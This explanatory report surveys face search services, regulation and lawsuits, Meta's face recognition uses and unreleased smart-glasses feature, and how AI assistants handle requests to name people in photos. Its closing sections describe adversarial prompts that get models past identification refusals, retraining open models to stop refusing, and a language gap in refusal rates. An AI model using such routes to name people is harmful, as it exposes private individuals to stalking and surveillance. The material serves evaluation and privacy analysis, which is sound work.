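Clearview's face search has also led police to the wrong person. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid over the theft of designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. A Louisiana sheriff's office had relied on a Clearview match. Reid spent nearly a week in jail before the authorities accepted their mistake. Nobody publishes a count of such cases, and those in which police only question the wrong person may never become public, so the known arrests cannot provide an error rate.

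### PimEyes

PimEyes sells face search to the public. It describes itself as "available for everyone" on its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, and says it searches billions of images. Users see pictures of similar faces and links to the pages where the pictures appeared. As with Clearview, users usually get the person's name from the linked page.

Clearview took many of its pictures from social networks, but the New York Times reported in 2022 that PimEyes did not include results from them. PimEyes's results came from sources such as news articles, blogs, review sites, wedding photographers' pages and pornography sites. Many people whose faces appear on such pages did not choose to be there and may not know that they are.

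PimEyes presents itself as a way for people to find pictures of themselves and protect their privacy. It can help, for example, someone whose former partner has posted intimate photos. But Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, found that a subscription costing €32.90 a month in Germany allowed searches for up to 75 faces a day, far more than most people would need to look for their own. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association quoted by Köver, warned that the service could be used for stalking and intimidation.

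Journalists have used PimEyes too. In 2023, a researcher working with a German podcast used it to find recent pictures of Daniela Klette, who had been in hiding for decades and was a suspected member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing militant group. Police arrested her in Berlin a few months later. Supporters of face search can cite this case, but the same search would also work on someone hiding from a violent partner.

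PimEyes advertises "99.5% Search Accuracy", but its home page doesn't explain what the figure measures. If it is the share of searches that find a person who is in the gallery, it doesn't measure how many wrong faces appear beside the right one. PimEyes leaves its customers to judge which faces are the right ones, and most of them have no training in comparing strangers' faces.

Collections of faces also create a security risk. *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a researcher had found an unprotected database belonging to ClarityCheck, another service for looking people up.

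### The platforms' objections to scraping

Scraping means using software to copy material from websites in bulk. Most large social networks forbid it in their terms of service. After the New York Times revealed Clearview's methods in January 2020, Twitter, Google, Facebook, Venmo and LinkedIn demanded that the company stop taking pictures from their sites. Its co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, replied that Clearview had a constitutional right to use public information.

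These demands had little visible effect, as the gallery has grown about twentyfold since then. Terms of service bind people who accept them, but a scraper may be able to copy a public page without opening an account. The platforms could not rely much on American anti-hacking law either. A federal appeals court held in 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, that copying pages open to everyone probably does not break that law, although a website can still sue over its terms.

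The platforms could have made copying harder by showing fewer photos to people who were not logged in, but then fewer people would have reached them through search engines and users would have had more trouble finding their friends. Sending Clearview a letter did not remove the copies it already held.

### Fines and the question of jurisdiction

Regulators outside the United States have treated the scraping as a violation of privacy law, even when the photos were public. Their main difficulty has been getting an American company to comply.

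| Place | Decision | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million fine, 2022 | Clearview has ignored it |
| Greece | €20 million fine, 2022 | Clearview has ignored it |
| France | €20 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | Clearview has ignored it; the regulator added a penalty |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine and ban on use, 2024 | The time for an appeal has passed; Clearview calls the fine unenforceable |
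| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine and enforcement notice, 2022 | The Court of Appeal heard the case in October |
| Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec | Orders from privacy commissioners, 2021 | Courts upheld the commissioners in 2026 |

The four EU fines total €90.5 million. In a June 2026 review of penalties against AI companies, Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, found that Clearview was the only company to ignore its European fines. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision and so lost the right to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024).

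Clearview's main defence is that these laws do not apply to it. After the French fine, Ton-That said that the company had no customers or offices in France and could not tell from a photo whether someone was French, as reported in Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. A face does not show where a person lives, so Clearview cannot remove everybody from one country. It can remove people who ask, but it has to find their faces in the gallery first.

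The Alberta Court of Appeal used this defence as a reason to rule against the company on 4 December 2026. *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court found a sufficient connection to the province partly because Clearview had designed its business so that it could not avoid collecting Albertans' faces. Clearview had also sold its services there before leaving Canada in July 2020. The court agreed with the province's privacy commissioner that the company had no reasonable purpose for collecting the data. British Columbia's appeal court had ruled against Clearview in February, according to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026).

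The British case depends on what counts as monitoring. UK data protection law covers a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had no power to fine Clearview. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back for a decision on the fine, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* explains that Clearview's images were "behaviourally rich" because they showed people drinking, smoking or attending sports events. The higher tribunal held that gathering, sorting and storing such images amounted to monitoring.

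Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The company denies that its technology monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also contends that its work for foreign governments falls outside UK law. Privacy International, a campaign group that has joined the case, replied that only governments can claim such an exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had appeared by early December.

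So far, these decisions have restricted who can use Clearview more than whose photos it can search. The company left Canada after the commissioners began investigating, and the Dutch regulator can punish Dutch organisations that use the service. But a Dutch person's photo can still appear in a search by an American police officer.

### The Illinois settlements

In the United States, BIPA has had more effect on who may search. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the law and settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, which would require written consent from the people in the database. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out. The company has since extended the opt-out to other states whose new privacy laws required it, including California and Virginia.

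A separate group of lawsuits sought money for everyone in the United States whose face was in the gallery. Clearview could not afford a settlement like Facebook's $650 million, so the lawyers negotiated a share of the company. If Clearview were sold or went public, the people in the gallery would receive the value of a 23% stake. Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $52 million. Split equally among 10 million people, that would be about $5 each before lawyers' fees.

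A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue from the date of the settlement's final approval. The settlement placed no new limits on what Clearview could do with the photos.

Two people in the gallery, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected that victims would profit from the growth of the business that had harmed them. The federal appeals court for Illinois did not reject the deal on this ground, because the two had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. It also accepted the stake's uncertain value, because a trial might have bankrupted Clearview before it paid anyone. The deal would have given each Illinois resident ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. On 13 July 2026, the court cancelled the approval because, Hamilton wrote, nobody had negotiated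 solely for those with the smallest share. All eight original representatives had also refused to support the deal, and the lawyers had replaced them.

The case returned to the trial court, and the people in Clearview's gallery have yet to receive anything from it. Facebook paid because it had the money and wanted to end the case against it. Clearview may hold pictures of far more people, but they can recover much less under the same law because the company is small.

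### The EU's ban on untargeted scraping

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or surveillance footage. The ban applies even if the photos were public and nobody has complained, so it avoids the problem of asking millions of unidentified people for consent.

Enforcement has been slow. Köver reported that Germany chose a regulator, the Federal Network Agency, only in the summer of 2026. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes, and it would not comment on any investigation. PimEyes remained online in Germany throughout. The agency could act without a complaint, but it would first have to decide whether the ban covers PimEyes.

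The ban probably covers PimEyes, since it collects faces from across the web without looking for particular people. But the wording refers to creating or expanding a gallery, so a company could argue that it had stopped adding faces and was only searching the ones it already had. Privacy law might still prohibit this, though the Clearview fines show how hard it is to enforce against a company abroad.

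### Did tagging prepare the ground?

One view is that photo tagging made open-world face search possible. Tagging got people used to naming their friends in photos, and in 2014 Acquisti and colleagues described tagging oneself and others as socially acceptable. It also produced labelled pictures of people who had posted none themselves. Global Voices reported that FindFace could find any photo that a user had posted and tagged publicly on VKontakte. If that report is right, tags fed directly into a gallery for identifying strangers.

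However, the evidence on FindFace is mixed. *How Russia's New Facial Recognition App Could End Anonymity* described a search of profile pictures, which need no tags because the profile already has a name. The man the Carnegie Mellon researchers found through a friend's profile is a better example of how other people's photos can expose someone, but the researchers did not say whether a tag on that photo supplied his name.

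Tagging enlarged the supply of named photos, but the evidence suggests that face search needed only public photos with names nearby. The dating-site experiment is strong evidence for this, because the researchers used one profile photo per person and no tags. PimEyes supports it too, since its results come from ordinary web pages. Clearview took pictures from Facebook but had no access to Facebook's face templates, so it had to compute its own. Tagged photos helped train Facebook's DeepFace, but other developers could train on public collections.

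Face search services might have taken a different form without social networks, which made other decisions that mattered more than tagging. Facebook required real names and made main profile photos visible to strangers. Without those two rules, the Carnegie Mellon researchers would have had far fewer names to match with the dating site's members. Face search could still have found politicians, professors and company directors through news sites and employers' pages, but many people with no public role would have been much harder to find.

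Google had a working face search by 2011 but withheld it. Other companies could still bring face search to market once they could buy or build the software and copy the photos. NTechLab and Clearview were small firms with much less to lose from a scandal than Google or Facebook.

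## Meta after 2021: deletion, narrower uses and smart glasses

Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and announced a few days later that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook. It has since brought the technology back to check suspected scam ads and to help people recover locked accounts. It has also built software that recognises people through smart glasses, but has not released it so far.

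### The shutdown of November 2021

More than a third of Facebook's daily users had face recognition switched on when Pesenti announced the shutdown, and Meta promised to delete more than a billion face templates. Facebook had about 1.93 billion daily users at the time, and a third of that is about 640 million. Many of the templates therefore probably belonged to people who did not use the site every day.

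Meta ended tag suggestions and the alerts introduced in 2017, and removed the Face Recognition setting. Users could still tag friends by hand, as they had before December 2010.

Pesenti attributed the decision to growing public concern about face recognition and a lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not mention the $650 million settlement with Illinois users, but EFF later argued that Meta had stopped only after it faced legal and financial consequences. The settlement did not force Meta to stop, because the company could still use face recognition on users who agreed to it. But unclear rules made further lawsuits more likely, so Pesenti's explanation overlaps with EFF's.

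### What blind users lost

Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind users had named people in about 4% of photos. After the shutdown, the software could still count the people in a photo but could no longer recognise them.

The 4% is a share of all photos, including those without people, so it understates how often the names helped with pictures of friends. Losing the names mostly meant more typing for sighted users, but it deprived blind users of information that others get by looking, unless the uploader tagged people by hand or named them in a caption.

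Pesenti called this a difficult trade-off. To name a friend for one blind user, Facebook had to keep a template of that friend and compare it with faces in photos. Meta could have asked people to stay enrolled only for this purpose, but it deleted all the templates.

### The uses Meta kept open

Pesenti described the change as a move from broad identification to "narrower forms of personal authentication". Authentication is a form of verification. His examples were recovering a locked account, proving one's identity to a financial service and unlocking a personal device.

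Pesenti also favoured face recognition that runs on a person's own device, without sending face data to a server, and said Meta would explore it for future devices. The company promised to "continue to be public about intended use", and it kept DeepFace.

### Scam ads

In October 2024, Meta announced that it was testing face recognition against "celeb-bait", scam ads that use pictures of famous people to attract victims. Meta's help page for public figures, *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*, explains how the check works.

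Meta computes signatures from the profile photos and other pictures the public figure has uploaded to Facebook and Instagram. It then compares these with faces in suspected scam content. If a face matches, Meta checks whether the ad misuses the person's image and, if so, removes it. The comparison presumably runs on Meta's servers, since the company already holds both sets of pictures.

This system creates signatures from photos on the person's own profile, whereas Tag Suggestions used friends' tags to enrol people. Meta deletes a signature if the person removes the photo behind it or withdraws permission. Otherwise, after 12 months it replaces the signature with a new one computed from the same photo, so the 12-month limit does little to restrict how long Meta can recognise someone who leaves the photo and the permission in place.

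Meta says it obtains consent "where required", so the default depends on local law. In the first trial, it notified public figures that it was enrolling them and let them opt out. When it extended the system to the EU and the UK in 2025, it asked public figures there to opt in. Reuters reported in 2024 that the first trial would cover about 50,000 public figures but exclude Illinois and Texas. Meta had settled with Texas less than three months earlier.

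At a false match rate of one in a million, comparing faces with a gallery of 50,000 people would produce, on average, about one false match for every 20 faces. But if the ad names the celebrity supposedly shown, Meta can compare the face with that person alone. A false match also does less harm in checking ads than in a search for a stranger, because Meta still has to decide whether the ad is a scam.

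Other people may also appear in a suspicious ad. Meta says it may "incidentally and temporarily" process their images but does not store the data. As with Tag Suggestions, these people may not have consented.

The scam check also partly replaces Facebook's 2017 alerts, which ordinary users have lost. Those alerts could warn any enrolled user about an impersonator's profile photo. The scam check began with public figures, although other people can also find their pictures on fake accounts.

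### Account recovery by video selfie

Meta announced the second test at the same time. A user locked out of an account, for example because a hacker changed the password, can upload a short video of their face. The software compares the video with the profile pictures on the account. Meta said it deletes the face data after the comparison, whether or not the face matches.

This is verification, so the number of other Facebook users doesn't affect the error rate. At a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger using their own face to try to take over someone's account would succeed about once in a million attempts. The user also knows the check is happening, because they have to record the video.

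The person who records the video may be an impostor trying to get into someone else's account. Meta then compares the impostor's face with the owner's profile pictures. The owner has not asked for that check, but it serves their interest if it keeps the impostor out. Unlike unlocking a phone, this process sends the video to Meta, so users have to trust the company to delete the face data.

### The plan for NameTag

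Meta had considered a broader use of face recognition before the shutdown. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) reported that the company tried to include face recognition in the first version of its Ray-Ban glasses in 2021, but dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical questions. According to IAPP, Andrew Bosworth, now Meta's chief technology officer, told an internal meeting that year that technology able to identify someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial". He said the company needed to debate access to it with the public.

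In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was again planning face recognition for its glasses. The feature, known inside the company as Name Tag or NameTag, would let a wearer identify people and ask Meta's AI assistant about them. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* described two versions that engineers had considered:

- one that recognises only people already connected to the wearer on a Meta platform
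- one that could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram.

The version limited to connections would apply Facebook's old restriction to the glasses. TechCentral.ie's *Meta plans facial recognition feature for smart glasses* (2026) also lists existing connections between users as one option. The broader version would let a wearer identify strangers by name, a capability Facebook said in 2017 it had no plans to offer.

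According to Biometric Update, Meta intended to introduce NameTag at a conference for blind people before offering it to the public. Blind people have a strong case for such a tool, because when a friend walks into a room they often have to wait for the friend to speak to know who it is. But the version that names only connections who have given permission would meet much of this need without naming strangers.

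According to the internal document, Meta planned to launch in a "dynamic political environment", when it expected the civil society groups most likely to attack it to be busy with other concerns. This plan is hard to reconcile with Pesenti's promise of openness or Bosworth's call for a public debate.

### The campaigners' objections

On the day of the New York Times report, EPIC (2026) asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate the plan and stop it. In a letter to Congress, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and 63 other organisations objected that face recognition in the glasses would harm people whether or not they used Meta's products or gave consent.

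On 13 April, EPIC joined more than 70 organisations, led by the ACLU, in a letter to Meta itself. They asked the company to "immediately halt and publicly disavow" the plan, according to Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties*. They also wanted Meta to:

- disclose any known cases of people using its wearable devices for stalking, harassment or domestic violence
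- reveal any discussions about the devices with US immigration agencies
- stop opposing laws that would require explicit consent for collecting biometric data.

Their main fear was that stalkers, scammers, federal agents and others could identify people without their noticing, and then link their names to information about their habits, relationships or health. This objection applies most strongly to the version for public accounts. If a wearer can recognise only connections, a stranger on the street stays anonymous. Some risk remains, because a violent former partner may still be connected to the person they are looking for, and the glasses might pick out a face in a crowd that the wearer had missed.

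The campaigners also argued that Meta's record gave people no reason to trust it, citing its earlier settlements over privacy and face data. Biometric Update added that Meta had laid off more than 100 employees who worked on privacy risk reviews and replaced most manual reviews with automated systems. Those reviews dated from Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC. These changes weaken the argument that Meta's own checks would protect bystanders, though they don't show that an automated review would have approved NameTag.

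Democratic senators asked Meta how it would obtain consent, test for bias and prevent misuse. Campaign groups also responded, although Meta had expected them to be too busy. In February, EFF had predicted that the political climate would not protect Meta from criticism, citing the public's reaction to a face recognition app used by immigration agents and fears that a feature of Amazon's Ring cameras for finding lost dogs could one day be used to search for people.

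### The code in the phone app

On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that much of the software already existed. It had found face recognition code in Meta AI, the phone app that connects to the glasses. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the code had been in the app since January and was on 50 million phones. Many of those phones may have belonged to people without the glasses.

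EFF confirmed the finding by static analysis, which means reading a program's code without running it. The findings of EFF and WIRED point to the following steps:

1. The glasses' camera captures the people in front of the wearer, and the app on the phone finds their faces.
2. A neural network turns each new face into a signature of 2,048 numbers.
3. The app compares the signature with those of known people in a database on the phone.
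4. If one matches, the app can show a "Person recognized" alert.
5. If none matches, the app crops the face, adds it to an index and stores it on the phone for later processing.

EFF said the numbers represented the positions of a person's facial features, but experts in the Illinois case had disagreed about whether Facebook's signatures worked that way.

Static analysis cannot show whether a program works on real faces. Another researcher tested this by connecting a phone to a computer, entering a few commands and adding a face to the app's database. According to EFF, the glasses then detected the face when it came into view. PetaPixel called the code dormant because ordinary users had no way to switch it on, while EFF called it active because the recognition software ran once someone supplied a face. Campbell (2026), in *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*, reported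 that the app was not sending biometric data to Meta's servers.

The size of the signatures roughly indicates how many people a phone could recognise. At four bytes per number, a common format, each signature takes up about 8 kilobytes. A thousand connections would need about 8 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photos. A billion people with public accounts would need about 8 terabytes, far more than a phone can store. But Facebook's researchers had shrunk a face description to 32 bytes by 2014, and an app could also send signatures to a server. The on-phone design therefore suits the version that recognises connections, but it doesn't rule out the version that recognises people with public accounts.

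The table compares the software with the two uses Meta had already introduced.

| | Scam ads | Account recovery | NameTag code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysed | Anyone in a suspected scam | The person asking for access | Anyone in the wearer's view |
| Compared with | Public figures' own photos | The account's profile pictures | Signatures on the wearer's phone |
| Who agrees | The public figure, by opt-in or opt-out | The person asking for access | Meta has not said |
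| Where it runs | Presumably Meta's servers | Meta's servers | The phone |
| What Meta or the app keeps | Public figures' signatures, renewed every 12 months | No face data after the comparison | Unrecognised faces, for an unknown time |

### Meta's reply and the removal

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the work was exploratory and the company had made no final decision on "what to do here, if anything". He also said Meta could not answer questions about how the feature would work because "the feature does not exist".

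This was true of a product that customers could use. Companies often put unfinished code into apps, and some of it never becomes a product. But Meta had gone well beyond discussing an idea by distributing working recognition software to millions of phones. It did not tell the public, despite having promised in 2021 to be open about such uses.

An update on 5 June, one day after WIRED's report, removed the code. EFF found that the alerts, the machine learning models and the databases for storing signatures were gone. According to Constantin, Meta denied that the timing was related to the report. But the code had been in the app for about five months, and the company has offered no other explanation that fits the timing as well.

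Meta declined to answer ten questions from WIRED, according to PetaPixel, including whether it had already created the database of known faces, how long the app would keep unrecognised faces and whether the app would ever send them to Meta. Meta also would not tell WIRED whether it planned to bring NameTag back or what had happened to any data from internal tests.

The missing database matters because Meta promised in 2021 to delete its old templates and would need new ones to recognise anybody. It could compute them from profile photos. It already computes signatures of public figures from their profile photos, but says it uses those only to detect scams.

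Bosworth spoke more openly about the idea in July, saying "I'd use it" in an interview quoted by Social Media Today and describing parties full of people whose names you should remember. Meta calls this "the cocktail party problem". Five years earlier, Bosworth had used the example of a dinner party to explain why the technology was controversial.

A dinner party also appears in a Meta patent document published on 13 August. Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, described a system that recognises who is in view and saves a clip whenever one of them does something, such as picking up an object or walking around. It then combines the clips into a highlight reel of the evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the document is weak evidence of a coming product. But the system it describes would do more than give the wearer a name,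 because it would sort a recording of people's behaviour by who they are.

Meta had apparently not launched NameTag by early December 2026.

### Which limits of photo tagging survive on glasses

Facebook's restriction to friends could also apply to glasses, since one version of NameTag has the same limit. But it would protect people less than it did in photos, because in the cocktail party problem the wearer has forgotten the person's name. Read literally, the FTC staff's 2012 advice would require express consent from a forgotten acquaintance, even one connected to the wearer online.

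A larger share of the names would also be wrong. Suppose a wearer has 300 connections with templates and sees 1,000 strangers in a day. At a false match rate of one in a million, the software would make 1,000 × 300 × 0.000001 = 0.3 false matches a day. If the wearer also meets ten connections and the software recognises 95% of them, it makes 9.5 correct matches. About 3% of the names would then be wrong, compared with one in 2,500 in the earlier photo example. The gallery and threshold are the same in both cases, but the glasses capture many more strangers than the photo did. A wearer who has forgotten a name is also less able than an uploader to notice a mistake.

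The version for public accounts would be far harder to run accurately. At the very low error rate implied by NIST's best mugshot results, each search of a billion people would produce about 0.25 false matches, so searching for all of the day's 1,000 strangers would produce about 250. Faces seen from moving glasses are usually harder to match than mugshots. Meta would need a stricter threshold or other clues, such as who lives nearby.

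Photo tagging also required somebody to upload a picture. Glasses remove this step, so the software can analyse a woman on a train even if nobody has posted a photo of her and the wearer has not chosen to take one. If the glasses show her name only to the wearer, she gets no notice, has no tag to remove and may never learn that the software recognised her.

A signal on the device can only partly replace the notice that Facebook sent to tagged users. Meta's glasses have a light that comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* that the company had added a safeguard while reportedly testing a "super-sensing" prototype. Biometric Update had described super sensing as a mode that keeps the cameras and sensors on so that AI can help the wearer remember the day. A light can warn people about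 a camera, but it can't show whether software is looking up their names, and it is little use as a warning if it stays on all day.

Facebook relied on quick deletion in Zellmer's case, but the code that WIRED found was designed to keep unrecognised faces. Suppose the wearer passes Maya on Monday and connects with her online on Friday. If the app still has Monday's picture, it could identify her in it and reveal where she had been before the two knew each other. The app could also later recognise someone who never opens an account, if the wearer could attach a name to the stored face.

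Keeping the data on the phone reduces some risks. Meta cannot easily combine faces it never receives, and a break-in at its data centres would not expose them. It may also help the company in court. An Illinois appeals court ruled in 2022 that Apple had not violated BIPA with its fingerprint and face unlocking, because the biometric data stayed on users' own devices and under their control. But those users had enrolled themselves, whereas NameTag keeps other people's face data on the wearer's phone, which those people do not control.

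As with photo tagging, a setting that lets Meta's users refuse recognition could keep them out of the gallery of faces that the system searches, but the system would still analyse their faces. People without accounts would have no such setting unless Meta built one for them. If Meta had to recognise these people to honour their refusal, it would need a template of each person's face.

Any limit that Meta sets would also apply only to its own software. In 2024, two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to face search engines, including PimEyes, and automatically searched for the faces of people they saw, without needing NameTag or Facebook's templates. But their system was a demonstration that took some technical skill to build, whereas Meta could have offered NameTag to ordinary customers through an app they already used.

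## AI assistants that are asked who is in a photo

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can answer questions about pictures, including who is in them. Their models can sometimes name a person without comparing the face with a gallery. The person's protection from being identified then depends mainly on the developer, which can train the model to refuse.

### How a model can name someone without a gallery

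DeepFace received one cropped face at a time, whereas a general model receives the whole picture, divided into small squares. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude's squares are 28 pixels wide and high, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 squares. A face 140 pixels wide and high would fill about 25 of them. The rest may show clothes, signs and surroundings, and the model processes all the squares together with the user's question.

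The model may have learned the face in training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in documents, using text and images from the internet and from licensed sources. News photos of politicians usually come with captions that name them, so a model that learns to predict captions also learns which names go with which faces, without anyone having to create a template.

DeepFace's last layer gave a score to each of 4,030 people. A language model instead scores every word or part of a word that could come next, including names. It has no match threshold, so if "Ben" has a probability of 5% and every other name has less, the model may still answer "Ben" unless its developer has trained it to say it doesn't know.

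Asking an AI assistant works best for famous people. In July 2023, Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the company's model could mainly identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. It recognised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not other people who worked there. Facebook's friends-only matching had the opposite limit. It could suggest the name of a user's cousin, but not of a film star the user had no connection with.

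A model can also work out a name from the rest of the picture. A football shirt narrows the possible names to a squad of perhaps 25 players, and the number on the back narrows them to one, even if the player is facing away. Captions, name badges, uniforms and places can also help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* and Anthropic's guide both state that the companies' models do not process metadata, the hidden details in an image file that could otherwise provide clues such as where and when someone took the picture.

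Some assistants can also search the web. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, a report on their abilities and safety tests, OpenAI (2025) explained that they could crop a picture and search the web while working on an answer. Such a model could read a company's name on a badge and look for the wearer on the company's staff page. This could identify people who are too obscure for the model to have learned their faces. If a developer connected the assistant to a face search service, the assistant would again be using a gallery, but one that belonged to the service.

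*Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) tried both designs on political candidates' Instagram pictures. The researchers used FaceNet512, a dedicated face recognition model, to compare each face with pictures of known candidates. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether a named candidate was present. FaceNet512 was faster and more accurate when they compared each picture only with the leading candidate of the same party, which reduced the gallery to one person.

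### What happens to the controls that tagging had

| Control in photo tagging | If the model learned the face in training | If the model uses clues or a web search |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the face template | There is no template; the knowledge is spread across the model's parameters | There is no template; the person can ask websites to remove pages |
| Switch recognition off | The person pictured has no setting | The person pictured has no setting |
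| Match only among friends | The model can name anyone it has learned | The model can name anyone whose details it finds |
| Notify the person, who can remove the tag | The name appears only in the user's conversation | The name appears only in the user's conversation |

Removing photos from the internet affects only models that developers train later. Suppose Maya, a former television presenter, takes her old pictures offline. A model trained on them last year still associates her face with her name, and she may not know that anyone has asked about her.

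A developer could let people opt out. Agarwal said that OpenAI was considering this, and that Google had let well-known people opt out of its celebrity recognition software. Agarwal cited that software, rather than photo tagging, as the precedent. But as with smart glasses, the software would have to recognise Maya to honour her request. An opt-out designed for celebrities also does little for someone a model identifies from a name badge.

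Developers have used two methods to stop models from naming people in photos. One is to blur faces before the model processes the picture, as Microsoft did in 2023, when its Bing chatbot told some users that "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat". Blurring prevents the model from recognising a face, but also from describing it. The other is to train the model to refuse. The model still processes the face, so a cleverly worded prompt may get it to name the person. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

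### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 with vision

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes two kinds of face identification tests that the company ran before it released GPT-4's image features widely. In one, the model had to name a well-known person from a single picture. In the other, it received a reference picture and had to find the same person in one or more other pictures. OpenAI used public collections of pictures of celebrities and members of Congress, and photos of its employees to represent private and semi-private people.

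OpenAI trained the model to refuse both kinds of request, and reported that it refused more than 98% of the time and that its accuracy fell to 0%. The accuracy tests offered five options, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. If both figures describe the same questions, a model that guessed on the remaining 2% would have been right only 0.4% of the time overall, which rounds to zero. The 0% therefore reflects the refusals, not an inability to recognise faces. OpenAI called its refusals for pictures of people "fairly broad but imperfect".

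The company also gave more than a thousand testers early access and sampled their prompts from July and August 2023 to see what they wanted. About 20% of the prompts were requests for a general explanation or description of a picture. This category included "who is this?" but also questions about objects and places, so the 20% figure doesn't show how many testers wanted a name.

The largest trial involved Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. From March to early August 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested a version in which GPT-4 described photos from their phones. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting a total of 25,000 descriptions a day on average. They used it for tasks such as reading menus, although one complained that it had confidently described an item that was not there.

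Many testers wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. The app told them at first, but it later began to obscure faces for privacy reasons. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand who was testing it, was disappointed and felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes shared the testers' frustration but distinguished describing a face from identifying its owner. It asked only for descriptions because it thought identification raised complicated legal issues that would take longer to resolve. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it was designing safeguards to let the app describe people without naming them, and that it hoped to find a way "someday" for blind people to identify others as sighted people do. A description can sometimes be enough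 for a blind user to work out who someone is, for example if the user knows that only one colleague has a red beard.

### The current rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's written rules now deal mainly with large-scale face recognition. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. The second rule would probably cover smart glasses that used an OpenAI model to name passers-by. The policies also forbid users to compile or distribute private information about people without their authorisation.

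Neither these policies nor the company's FAQ on image inputs states whether ChatGPT will name someone in a single uploaded photo. The FAQ lists ten limitations, including poor performance on medical scans and rotated text, but none concerns naming people.

OpenAI's rules on personal information make an exception for public figures, but it is unclear whether the exception covers faces. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, models must not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online (OpenAI, 2025). For public figures, they may provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. For example, a model may give out a mayor's office phone number but not a personal one. A mayor's name is also public, so one could read the rule as allowing a model to name the mayor in a photo.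 But the rule does not mention faces, and OpenAI may have written it with only text requests in mind.

Anthropic warns developers in its guide that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The guide lists no exception for public figures.

The guide refers readers to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to individual users, developers and the customers of products that use Claude. A copy archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* prohibits users from collecting or soliciting biometric data, "including facial recognition", without permission. The refusal described in the guide does not depend on permission, so a blind user whose friend has agreed to face recognition may comply with this part of the policy and still not get the friend's name from Claude.

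### How often models refuse or get the name right

In tests that OpenAI published in April 2025, o3, o4-mini and the older o1 all scored a perfect 1 on ordinary requests to identify a person. On adversarial prompts, which try to get around a refusal, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. If these scores are the share of prompts handled correctly, the models failed on about 5, 12 and 23 of every 100 adversarial prompts. In a failure, the model may have invented a name rather than given the right one.

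These results may not apply to newer models. The text on vision in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests of disallowed requests that combine words and pictures, but does not mention a separate test of identifying people.

*MultiPriv* (2025) compared how often many models refused privacy tasks in English and Chinese. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused at high rates, especially when a task involved re-identifying someone or linking several pieces of information. Most open models rarely refused, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused no more than 0.34% of requests in any category. Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were in between. The tasks covered health, finances and location as well as identity, so Claude's intermediate refusal rate does not show that it named people from their faces.

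Phi-3.5-vision, a small open model, refused 35.5% of the identity requests in English but only 0.21% in Chinese. A developer that tests refusals only in English could miss such a gap.

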